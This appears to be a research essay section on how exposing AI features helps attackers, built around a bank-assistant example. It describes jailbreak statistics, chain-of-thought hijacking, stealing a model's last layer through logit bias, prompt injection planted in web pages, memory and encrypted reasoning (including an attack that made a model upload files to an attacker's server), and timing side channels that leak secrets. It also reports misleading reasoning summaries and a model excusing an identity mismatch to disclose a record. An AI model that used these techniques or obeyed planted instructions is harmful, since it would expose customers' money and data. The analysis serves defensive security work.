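Sycophancy is also only a proxy for how a model responds to changes in its trace, since it concerns pressure from the user. A better test would make the same harmful edits to the traces of models with high and low scores and compare how much their answers changed. Brůna and colleagues found that injected reasoning alone did not make any of their three models comply, which gives some reason to doubt a simple link.

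### Harm from reasoning and harm from showing it

Trend Micro tested DeepSeek-R1 more broadly with Garak, an open-source tool from the chip maker NVIDIA that sends large numbers of automated prompt attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when they aimed to steal sensitive data or produce insecure output than when they aimed at toxic text, jailbreaks, theft of the model or made-up software packages. In the summary of its article, Trend Micro attributes this difference to the exposed reasoning, but in the body it only suspects that the reasoning played a part and says that further research is necessary.

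The results can't show whether the visible trace made the attacks easier, because Trend Micro did not repeat them with the trace hidden. Some kinds of attack may be easier than others, or R1 may have had less training against them. The trace more plausibly helps with data theft, since any secret that appears in it has already leaked. It is less clear why seeing the reasoning would help an attacker get insecure output, such as code that is dangerous to run.

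Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, used Garak to compare reasoning models with similar models that don't reason, in the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. Overall, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the reasoning models (42.5 per cent against 45.5), but the difference varied greatly with the type of attack:

| Type of attack | Success without reasoning (%) | Success with reasoning (%) |
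|---|---|---|
| Automated jailbreak search | 30.8 | 63.0 |
| Text added after the request | 7.7 | 29.9 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| Terminal control codes | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| General prompt injection | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Requests for malware | 84.4 | 65.5 |
| Malicious web scripts | 33.1 | 4.4 |

The small overall advantage depends on how the tests are weighted, because 17 of the 35 were role-play jailbreaks. If each of the seven types has equal weight, the average is 45.1 per cent with reasoning and 44.4 per cent without, which is a small disadvantage.

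Results also differed between model families. The automated jailbreak search, which refines an attack over several steps, succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7 per cent against DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. In the Llama family, the attack succeeded less often against the reasoning model, at 25.9 per cent compared with 48.1 per cent for the model without reasoning. All six figures for this attack are multiples of one twenty-seventh, which suggests that each may rest on as few as 27 attempts. The two Llama models also differ in size and come from different companies, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap between them.

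Zhou and colleagues found a similar split between R1 and V3. Jailbreaks succeeded less often against R1 than against V3 (73.9 per cent versus 84.6), but direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the system's instructions, succeeded more often (34.7 per cent versus 26.5).

Using one model with reasoning switched on and off gives a cleaner comparison. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and GLM4.6. Without an attack, both models refused almost every harmful request in either mode. Under three kinds of jailbreak, both refused less often with reasoning on, by between 6 and 35 percentage points. The largest drop was from 92.3 to 57.4 per cent, for Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute this to a long trace drawing the model's attention away from the original request, so that the request has less influence by the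 time the model answers.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) exploited reasoning differently, by surrounding harmful requests with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving. Their attack succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on each of four commercial models. It works by changing what the model reasons about, and the attacker does not need to read that reasoning.

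Reasoning can even make a refusal reveal private information. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis on file. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused for 75 per cent of people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25 per cent of those who didn't, and it mostly answered "no" for the rest of those without one. The model looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so an attacker who saw only the final answers could treat a refusal as evidence of a diagnosis.

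But reasoning also helped some models apply the rules. In another of these tests, a user logged in under one name claimed to be someone else, who had permission to see a record. Gemma 4 12B disclosed the record in 84 per cent of cases without reasoning but only 3 per cent with it, because it compared the two names when reasoning. Qwen3 8B disclosed it in about 90 per cent of cases with or without reasoning, and when reasoning it made excuses for the mismatch.

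Hiding the trace would not remove the weaknesses that come from reasoning itself, and switching reasoning off to remove them could also lose some of its security benefits. To measure the harm of showing the trace, an experiment would have to give every attacker the same reasoning model, system prompt and settings, and vary only whether the attacker can see the trace. It would assign attackers to the two groups at random and allow each attacker the same number of tries. A third group, attacking the same model with reasoning switched off, would show the effect of reasoning itself.

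The experiment would also need attackers who adapt, because a fixed list of prompts can reveal leaked secrets and harmful material in a trace but can't show whether reading one refusal improves the next attempt. It would have to score each aim separately and count a secret as stolen if it appears anywhere the attacker can see. For jailbreaks, it should record the number of tries before the first success as well as the success rate, since an attacker who reads the traces may reach the same result much sooner.

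## Explanations, confidence scores, sources and memory as ways in

The comparison that would settle premise 2 for reasoning traces also works for other features. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, apply it to explanations of a model's predictions. They define the extra leakage as

Δ = M(attacker with the explanation) − M(attacker without it),

where M is any measure of success that suits the attack, and the attacker's background knowledge and number of queries stay the same. They reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Many of these studies changed the attack method along with the explanation, so the explanation often accounts for only part of the improvement.

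### Explanations of predictions

A bank may score loan applications with a simpler model, which turns numbers such as income, debts and years at the same address into a single score. An explanation shows the applicant how much each number counted, which can expose a mistake, such as a debt the applicant has already repaid. One common explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input.

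For a linear model, a single gradient gives away the weights. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

In a linear scoring model, if x₁ rises by one, the score rises by w₁, whatever the applicant's other figures are. The gradient is therefore the complete list of weights, (w₁, w₂, …, w_d). If the score is twice the income minus three times the debts, the gradient used as an explanation is (2, −3) for every applicant, and anyone who sees one explanation can copy the model. Someone who saw only scores would need about as many queries as the model has inputs.

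*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that the problem extends beyond linear models to a small neural network with one hidden layer of units that output zero for any negative input. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and is linear inside each one, so its gradient is constant within a region and changes at the boundary. The difference between the gradients on the two sides of a boundary gives the weights of one hidden unit, apart from their sign. An attacker can find the boundaries by repeatedly halving a line between two points, then determine the signs with a few more queries. For *h* hidden units, the whole attack takes on the order of *h* log *h* queries, however many inputs the model has.

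Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained only on predictions needed 1,000 queries. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed by only a factor of ten. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages them over several slightly altered versions of the input, made practically no difference to the attacker.

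Explanations can also leak training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular record. Training tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from. Small changes to those records therefore have little effect on the prediction, so the values in their gradients are small and vary little. The attack classes a record as training data if the variance of these values falls below a threshold.

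The attack beat guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, but failed on photographs and on two datasets with few features. It also failed when the service released SmoothGrad explanations, so smoothing seemed to protect the training data even though it gave no protection against copying. Combining the explanation with the model's prediction worked no better than using the more informative of the two alone. For a service that already returns its full list of probabilities, Δ could therefore be close to zero.

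Later attacks succeeded where this one had failed. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues used several kinds of explanation, including SmoothGrad, to choose which parts of a photograph to alter, and then measured how much the model's confidence fell. The attack identified 2.2 to 3.7 per cent of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the others. Guessing with the same error rate would identify only 0.1 per cent of the training images. But altering the images without using explanations also worked much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

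Sometimes the applicant's own data is at risk. Another common explanation, the Shapley value, measures how far one input moved the prediction from the average. For a linear model it is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is the average applicant's value. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can solve this for xᵢ. An applicant who posts an explanation online to complain about a refusal may therefore disclose their income. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack of this kind by Luo and colleagues on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attackers submitted their own data to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then used what they had learned to reconstruct other people's inputs from their explanations.

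Altering an explanation can reduce what it leaks while keeping most of its usefulness. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers, capping extreme values, masking some of the scores and adding noise. These changes cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, with an average loss of utility below 3.3 per cent. This is good evidence against premise 3 for membership leaks, but not for copying. In an experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, slightly altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

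These explanations are all numbers or maps computed from numbers. The bank's assistant discloses no gradient when it explains an answer in words, and Oksuz and colleagues found few mature privacy attacks on explanations from language models. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for numerical explanations but largely untested for written ones.

### Confidence scores

A language model's interface can return the probability of each token it produces. A bank could use these probabilities to send doubtful answers to staff. They are less clearly useful to customers, because marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with a model more, with no sign that they found more errors.

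Token probabilities can also reveal part of the model. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix W, which has *l* rows and *h* columns, to produce a score, called a logit, for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The list of logits is much longer than the internal list. In Meta's first Llama models, for example, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192.

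Every list of logits is thus a combination of the same *h* columns. If *h* were 2, an attacker could collect two lists from different prompts, and every further list would be a combination of those two. With a real model, the attacker collects lists until any further list is a combination of those already collected, and the number needed to reach that point is *h*. The lists also determine W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

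The interfaces did not return complete lists of logits. They returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five likeliest tokens, but they also had a setting called logit bias, which lets a developer make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used it to push unlikely tokens into the top five. Suppose the attacker adds a bias B to token *i* and compares it with a reference token R. The conversion to probabilities subtracts the same amount from both, so that amount cancels out:

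zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

where z is the original logit and y is the log-probability that the interface returns. Each query gives four such differences, and the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for about $200. They estimated that extracting its last layer would cost $2,000, but did not do so, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI confirmed the widths. The last layer is only a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

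Hiding the probabilities would not have stopped attackers from recovering the logits. An attacker who can only set the logit bias can raise a token's score until the model outputs it, then infer the original logit from the bias needed. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the interface also returned probabilities. The bias setting was therefore the more important weakness, and it is not a trust-building feature. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the setting, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or refusing requests that use both the bias and the probabilities.

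An ordinary customer needs even less detail. If the bank's app labels each answer as high, medium or low confidence, the label carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, whereas the attack recovered four logits per query to a precision of about 23 bits each. The label would be almost useless for reconstructing the model, though it could still mislead people if it is badly calibrated.

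### Refusals that give reasons

When a bank refuses a loan, it can tell the applicant what would have changed the decision, for example £200 less in monthly debt payments. This is called a counterfactual explanation. It gives the applicant something to act on, but it also gives an attacker a point just across the model's decision boundary.

Oksuz and colleagues report that Aïvodji and colleagues used such explanations to copy a model trained on US census data. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time. Offering several varied alternatives gives an applicant more choice, but it also made the copying easier. Khouna and colleagues recovered some decision trees exactly. Adding carefully measured noise when generating the explanations may help. In an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues, this reduced copying towards the level possible without explanations,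 and the advice remained partly useful.

A chatbot's refusals raise a similar problem, because an honest customer and an attacker both want to know what to change. Take the earlier example of a request that succeeds only if ten yes/no conditions are all right. Naming the wrong condition cut the maximum from 1,024 tries to 11, so a vaguer reason might seem a good compromise. Suppose the conditions fall into *m* equal groups and each refusal names only a group that contains a mistake. Each refusal then rules out one combination of settings within that group, so the attacker needs at most

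*m*(2^(10/*m*) − 1) + 1

tries.

| What the refusal names | Maximum number of tries |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 |
| One of two groups of five conditions | 63 |
| One of five groups of two conditions | 16 |
| The exact condition | 11 |

Even a very vague reason gives a patient attacker most of the benefit. Real refusals are less consistent than in this example, and real attackers may not know which conditions belong to which group, but the example suggests that giving vague reasons is a weak defence.

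Limiting the number of refusals looks more promising. An honest customer has usually made one mistake and can correct it after one clear explanation, whereas an attacker may need ten explanations. If the bank passed a conversation to staff after three refusals, this would affect few honest customers. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, but this is harder at a bank that checks its customers' identities than with a chatbot people can use anonymously.

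Explaining a rule is dangerous when an attacker can satisfy it by rewording a request without making the request any safer. The exceptions that Trend Micro found in DeepSeek-R1's trace could be satisfied this way. But if the assistant explains that it can't raise a transfer limit until the customer has confirmed their identity in the app, an attacker learns nothing useful, because confirming the customer's identity is what the bank wants. The bank can therefore explain rules about identity, permissions and amounts in full, and say less about how it recognises a harmful request.

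### Cited sources and web access

The case for premise 1 is strongest when the sources are real and people open them. But to find current sources, an assistant has to read text written by strangers, and this text becomes part of the same input as the customer's question. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as places where an attacker can embed instructions.

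In the 2026 web-page experiment by Ye and colleagues, planted commands succeeded between 2 and 70 per cent of the time on models of moderate size, depending on how strongly the commands registered as user text. An attacker who can test different wordings on a similar model can raise the success rate from the low end of that range towards the high end.

The risk to a customer also depends on how often the assistant comes across a planted page. If a share *q* of pages contain an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds while the assistant reads *n* pages is

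1 − (1 − *qp*)^*n*.

Suppose one page in a thousand contains an attack and the assistant reads five pages per answer. If 2 per cent of attacks succeed, about one answer in 10,000 goes wrong, and if 70 per cent succeed, about one in 290 does. When the risk is this small, reading twice as many sources roughly doubles it, so checking facts more thoroughly exposes the customer to more attacks. An attacker can also raise the chance that particular customers' assistants read an attack page by writing one on a subject those customers are likely to ask about.

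A citation can make the attacker's page more credible too. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even random links raised trust, and participants rarely opened them. If a planted page persuades the assistant to recommend a fraudulent investment, a link to that page may make the recommendation more convincing.

The bank can keep much of the benefit of showing sources by citing only documents it controls, such as its terms and list of fees. The customer can still open the source, which is where Kim and colleagues found the gain in their study. This covers most questions about the bank's own products. For questions about the wider world, the bank could use a separate assistant that can read the web but has no account data or payment tools. An attacker who planted a web page could still distort that assistant's answers, but couldn't use it to move money or steal records. Neither design protects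 the customer from an instruction planted in a payment description, which the main assistant has to read to do its job.

### Memory

Memory lets the assistant recall that a customer is saving for a deposit and doesn't want investment advice. Customers don't have to repeat themselves, and they may trust the assistant more because it seems to know them. It is less clear that memory gives them better grounds for trust, since it helps them judge an answer only if they can see what the assistant has stored and how it used that information.

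Memory makes a single successful attack last. Once the assistant saves a planted instruction, that instruction goes back into its input whenever it consults the stored note, without the attacker doing anything more. Suppose the note has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm in each later session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of harm at least once in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

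The clearest documented case is an experimental attack called MINJA, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Chu reports that it planted entries in agents' memories with a success rate of 98.2 per cent, using only ordinary queries and without needing direct access to the memory. This rate counts the entries that reached the memory, so it doesn't show how often they later caused harm. Other researchers in Chu's survey found that planted entries could change the course of later tasks.

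Chu also reports a production incident in which a document from a routine web search corrupted an agent's memory, but gives no product, date or victim, so MINJA is better evidence. The survey covers 116 papers up to April 2026, and none of the benchmarks in it tests attacks that build up across sessions. A developer can therefore report good results on standard tests without having tested memory.

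A safer memory could store facts in fixed fields instead of free text. A savings goal needs an amount and a date, and neither field can hold an instruction. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection for the same reason. The bank could show each new entry to the customer for approval, which would also let the customer check the assistant. However, the assistant would be unable to store anything that doesn't fit a field.

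### Factual accuracy and refusals

Making an assistant more accurate can also earn trust, but some ways of doing so can weaken its refusals. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a small addition to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on false answers, which gave them a direction in the model's internal activity that leads to false statements. They then steered the model in the opposite direction with increasing strength, and tested its accuracy and its responses to two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

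| Strength of push towards truth | Accuracy on factual questions (%) | Harmful responses, AdvBench (%) | Harmful responses, StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

A mild push did little harm but also hardly improved accuracy. At the strengths that clearly raised accuracy, the refusals collapsed.

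To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues individually switched off the model's attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. Some heads contributed to both false answers and refusals. Suppressing the 20 heads with the greatest overlap made the model produce many more harmful responses. This supports the explanation that truthfulness and refusal share components, although an equally strong push in an unrelated direction might also have damaged the refusals.

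The finding doesn't show that all training for accuracy has this effect. Two published methods of editing a model's internal activity to make it more truthful also weakened the refusals of the same Llama model. But when Mahmoud and colleagues used ordinary training on harmless common-sense questions, harmful responses on AdvBench rose from 0.77 to 9.23 per cent for Llama and stayed at 0.19 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's truthfulness score didn't rise (34.8 before training and 34.6 after), so greater truthfulness can't explain its weaker refusals in this test.

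Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to avoid the damage. They identified the internal directions involved in refusal and removed from each training update *g* the part that lay along them:

g⊥ = g − Π(g),

where Π(g) is that part. After this training, Llama gave harmful responses to 0.58 per cent of the AdvBench requests, and its truthfulness score rose to 36.5. Qwen's rate on AdvBench fell from 0.19 per cent to zero, but on StrongReject it rose slightly, from 1.28 to 1.60 per cent. Its truthfulness also improved. So for these two models, at least, the conflict was largely avoidable. Both are small, older open models, and the experiments say little about companies that train for accuracy and refusal together from the start.

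### Leaks and channels

Premise 2 therefore holds for several features besides visible reasoning, in two ways. A feature can leak information that helps an attacker who reads the system's output, or it can open a channel that lets an attacker's text reach the model.

| Feature | What the attacker gains | Leak or channel |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical explanations | The model's weights, training records or another person's data | Leak |
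| Confidence scores | Part of the model's last layer | Leak |
| Reasons for refusals | What to change in the next attempt | Leak |
| Cited sources and web access | A place to plant instructions | Channel |
| Memory | A place to keep instructions, and personal data to steal | Both |

Visible reasoning is a leak, and becomes a channel as well if the interface accepts edited reasoning.

A developer can reduce a leak by showing less detail, showing it to fewer people or limiting the number of queries. These limits have to cover every output that carries the same information. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test of MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to a model's confidence scores to hide which records it was trained on. The service still released its explanations, and attacks that used them still scored 0.872 to 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The limits also have to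 be in place before an attack, because a developer can't take back a secret that an attacker has already copied.

None of these measures does much about a channel. Limiting queries can't stop an attack that needs only one web page, and making output less detailed doesn't hinder an attacker who never sees it. The developer has to restrict which outside text the model reads and, since some of that text will always be necessary, what the model can do after reading it. Closing a channel stops new attacks through it at once, but if the assistant has memory, instructions it has already stored can still take effect until the developer finds and deletes them.

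## Hiding the reasoning from users

According to premise 3 of the trade-off, no practical design can keep a feature's benefit to users while removing its benefit to attackers. For visible reasoning, the simplest design to try is hiding the reasoning trace. If users could still check the model's work without the trace, premise 3 would be false for this feature.

### What the companies decided

In September 2024, OpenAI chose to hide the raw reasoning trace of its first reasoning model, o1, from users. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as factors in the decision. OpenAI wanted to be able to search the trace for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating the user. Such monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not train the trace to follow its content policies, and it did not want users to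 see text that might break them. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision "has disadvantages". To make up for some of them, it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and showed users a reasoning summary, written by a model, in place of the raw trace.

In early 2025, DeepSeek instead invited developers to "view, display, and distill" R1's reasoning. A month later, Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw trace as a research preview. Anthropic's reasons included trust and its safety research, which had looked for deception by finding contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers. It hid part of a trace only in rare cases where the text could do serious harm, such as information about dangerous weapons. Competition seems to have affected OpenAI too. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) observed in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in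 Large Language Models* that ChatGPT began to display more of its reasoning after R1 came out, though often in what looked like summaries.

Anthropic's openness didn't last. Anthropic's *extended thinking* shows that the Claude 4 models, released later in 2025, returned summaries. For developers who build on hosted models today, the rules are in the documentation of OpenAI, in Anthropic's *Thinking*, in Google's *Gemini thinking* and in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*:

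| Company | Can developers read the raw trace? | Reasoning summary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | On request; for the newest models, the developer's organisation may have to verify its identity |
| Anthropic | No | By default on older models, on request on newer ones |
| Google | No | On request |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Not needed |

Anthropic uses a separate model to write the summaries, and several of its newer models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI makes an exception for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers who run these models themselves can pass on the raw trace, and says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now.

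The bank sits between the AI company and the customer, so these rules apply to the bank first. If it builds its assistant on a hosted model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, its staff can't read the reasoning trace either.

### Protecting users and protecting trade secrets

A company may hide reasoning traces to protect people, since a trace can contain harmful instructions or private data that the answer leaves out. It may also want to stop competitors from using the traces for distillation. To protect people, it could hide only the dangerous traces, as Anthropic did in February 2025. But competitors mostly want the harmless ones, such as a long solution to a mathematics problem, because they teach a model how to reason. Preventing distillation would require hiding these too, so harmful content alone is a poor explanation for hiding every trace.

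The companies' own documents cite both safety and preventing distillation. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users get only summaries "for safety", while its current guide lists several restrictions on reusing hidden reasoning as safeguards against distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* connects the two aims by arguing that a model distilled without permission can inherit Claude's abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. This is a real safety concern, although it also matches Anthropic's commercial interest.

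A trace is more useful to a competitor than an answer because it gives the new model an example of every step. A competitor may need very few traces. Chen, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which an open model beat o1-preview by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics after training on 1,000 questions with carefully chosen traces, combined with a method for controlling how long the model reasons.

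Summaries of a model's reasoning can help others train their own models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues collected answers and reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4 mini and trained another model to guess the full reasoning behind them. A small open model scored 68.4 per cent on a mathematics test when trained on the answers alone, and 76.0 per cent when trained with the guessed reasoning. A company that wants to stop distillation therefore has a reason to withhold summaries too, even when they contain nothing harmful.

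Distillation has also caused disputes between American and Chinese companies, with OpenAI and Anthropic accusing Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. In an exploratory test, Panfilov and colleagues gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a short opening taken from Claude's hidden reasoning. Kimi's answers became closer to Claude's in style, and some nearly matched Claude's answers. This fits the suspicion that Kimi learned from Claude, but it is weak evidence because language models tend to continue in the style of whatever opening they get.

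### What users and developers lose

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the day OpenAI announced o1, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) objected that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not see. He builds software on language models and wants to know how a model handled a complex prompt, so he called the decision to hide the reasoning "a big step backwards". He took OpenAI's mention of "competitive advantage" to mean that it wanted to stop others from training on its reasoning.

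Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly refuses a refund. The cause could be an ambiguous line in the system prompt, a misread date or a sentence in an uploaded invoice. A developer who can see the trace might find the cause in a minute. Otherwise, the developer has to change one thing at a time and rerun the request, which is the same slow search that hiding the trace is supposed to force on attackers.

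The companies' main reply is that summaries keep what matters. Anthropic says that a summary preserves the key ideas of the reasoning while preventing misuse. Both OpenAI and Anthropic still charge for the full reasoning, whether or not the developer sees a summary. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers also complained of missing summaries for the model o3. According to a reply setting out the position inside the company, this was expected behaviour under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. A bank most needs to know what the model was doing when an assistant uses tools.

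Even when users receive a summary, it may mislead them. Panfilov and colleagues compared the official summary of Claude Opus 4.8's work on a competition problem with the hidden reasoning they had recovered. The summary showed Claude working steadily through the geometry, but in the recovered trace it recognised the problem and wrote down the correct answer before solving anything. They also found traces from OpenAI's models that were hard for a person to read, which a fluent summary would hide. They report a considerable number of misleading summaries but no rate, and their recovered traces may contain copying errors. Still, the examples are a reason not to treat a summary as a record of the model's reasoning. In the small study by Palod and colleagues, summaries improved people's judgement slightly, but chance could explain the improvement.

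Withholding the reasoning can also hide an attack in progress. If an instruction planted in an invoice has changed the assistant's plan, it may show up in the trace even when it doesn't in the answer, as often happened with the planted hints in Young's tests. A customer might overlook it, but a program that reads every trace for the bank would be less likely to.

### How encrypted reasoning leaked

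Hosted models often keep nothing between requests, so the bank's software sends the whole conversation back each time the customer writes. To continue its earlier work, the model needs its old reasoning too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore give the software an encrypted copy of the trace, which it can't read or alter but returns with the next message. This saves the AI companies storage and suits customers who don't want those companies to keep their data.

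The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted encrypted reasoning from one conversation in another, even under a different account. He concluded that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. In one test, a number that a model had reasoned about under one account appeared in a conversation under another. Green reported the problem in May 2026. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his results, and Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

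Panfilov and colleagues turned the weakness into a practical attack. The companies had trained their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but a cheaper model from the same company could often read the same encrypted block and was less likely to refuse. The researchers sent blocks from strong models to weaker ones, which wrote out the contents, so they didn't have to break the encryption or overcome the strong model's refusals. The attack worked on models from all three companies, with some exceptions such as Claude Fable 5, whose reasoning no other Claude model they tested could read.

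Because they had no original traces to compare with the copies, they used 120 programming problems to check whether the length of each copy matched the number of reasoning tokens the company billed. Most matched closely, which suggests that little was missing but can't confirm every word. They estimated that decoding would be cheap, at about $720 for 10,000 long traces, or 7 cents each.

The attack also put other people's data at risk, because developers often publish records of their AI sessions. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Some of the personal data belonged to people invented for benchmarks, but real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Only 0.3 per cent of blocks contained a leak,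 but because a session has many blocks, 4.9 per cent of sessions contained at least one leak.

Some of these developers had probably tried to be careful. In a separate count of real users' sessions, 64 of 704 private items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. These items may have come from the model's memory, or the user may have deleted them from the readable text before publishing it. Asking the assistant to remove private data from a session could also cause a leak, because the model sometimes listed that data in its hidden reasoning, where users could not see or delete it.

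Encrypted reasoning also gave attackers a new channel to the model. Panfilov and colleagues got one model to reason about an instruction to send files to an outside server, then placed the encrypted reasoning in another model's conversation. When asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, the second model wrote one that also uploaded the file to the attacker's server. Someone who resumed a shared session containing such encrypted reasoning would have seen nothing suspicious, and a filter that checked only the visible text would have missed the instruction. If the reasoning had been unencrypted, the instruction would at least have been readable to both.

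### The repairs and their limits

Panfilov and colleagues told the companies about their attacks before publishing, and by August 2026 the attacks no longer worked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation confirms that both have since restricted the reuse of reasoning. OpenAI discards it when a conversation moves to another model family, a weaker model or another organisation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also discards it when someone edits the earlier conversation or the end user's identifier changes. For Google, the evidence of a fix is the researchers' report that the attack stopped working.

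Anthropic confirms that users could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before an encrypted block. It now checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. This check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. A second check, which ties blocks to the account that created them, covers four models. Neither company's newest checks cover all its older models, so developers who have published old sessions should still delete the encrypted blocks and replace any passwords the assistant handled.

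Anthropic's check can now cause errors for honest developers, because many programs shorten a long conversation to save money or change the available tools halfway through. Developers can avoid the error by discarding the affected reasoning, but the model may then have to repeat some of its work at their expense. The companies could avoid the problem by keeping every trace on their own servers and giving developers only a random reference number. Nobody could then decode a published block, but the companies would have to store far more data.

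Even then, a sufficiently persuasive request might get the model to repeat its earlier reasoning, because the model has to read that reasoning to use it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe encrypted traces as only "semi-hidden".

The length of the reasoning can reveal information too. Matthew Green gave a model a secret and told it never to disclose the secret. He then asked the model to do a short calculation if one bit of the secret was 0 and a long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, but the number of tokens and the waiting time revealed the bit. He tested this on an eight-bit secret, with ten trials per bit.

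Suppose the bank's system prompt contains a limit, in whole pounds up to £10,000, above which staff review a transfer. There are 10,000 possible limits, so a thief could find the right one with 14 yes/no questions (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3). At ten trials per question, that takes 140 exchanges, and the thief doesn't need to read any of the reasoning. The bank could notice so many odd requests, but it would do better to keep the limit in its payment software, where the model has no access to it.

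### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key should have to stay secret, because an army can change a key much more easily than a whole system. Engineers now apply the principle to security in general.

The encryption of reasoning traces failed even though the attackers never broke the cipher or obtained the key. The companies' servers would use the key for almost anyone who sent them an encrypted block, so having the block was almost as useful as having the key. Matthew Green found this weakness in a weekend, although the companies hadn't published how their encryption worked.

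The bank can test its assistant against this principle by imagining that every trace will be published tomorrow. If thieves could then move customers' money, the assistant was never secure, and hiding the traces only delayed the theft. A confirm button outside the model passes the test, because knowing about the button doesn't let a thief press it. A rule that lets the assistant discuss another person's account with any user who sounds official enough fails. An attacker can discover such a rule by trial and error, even without seeing a trace.

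Hiding the trace can still be worthwhile as an extra obstacle. A language model's refusals depend on patterns that nobody can fully list or test, so some will fail Kerckhoffs's test however carefully the bank works. If an attacker needs hundreds of tries instead of ten, the bank has time to notice. Relying on that delay as the only protection for money or account records would be a mistake.

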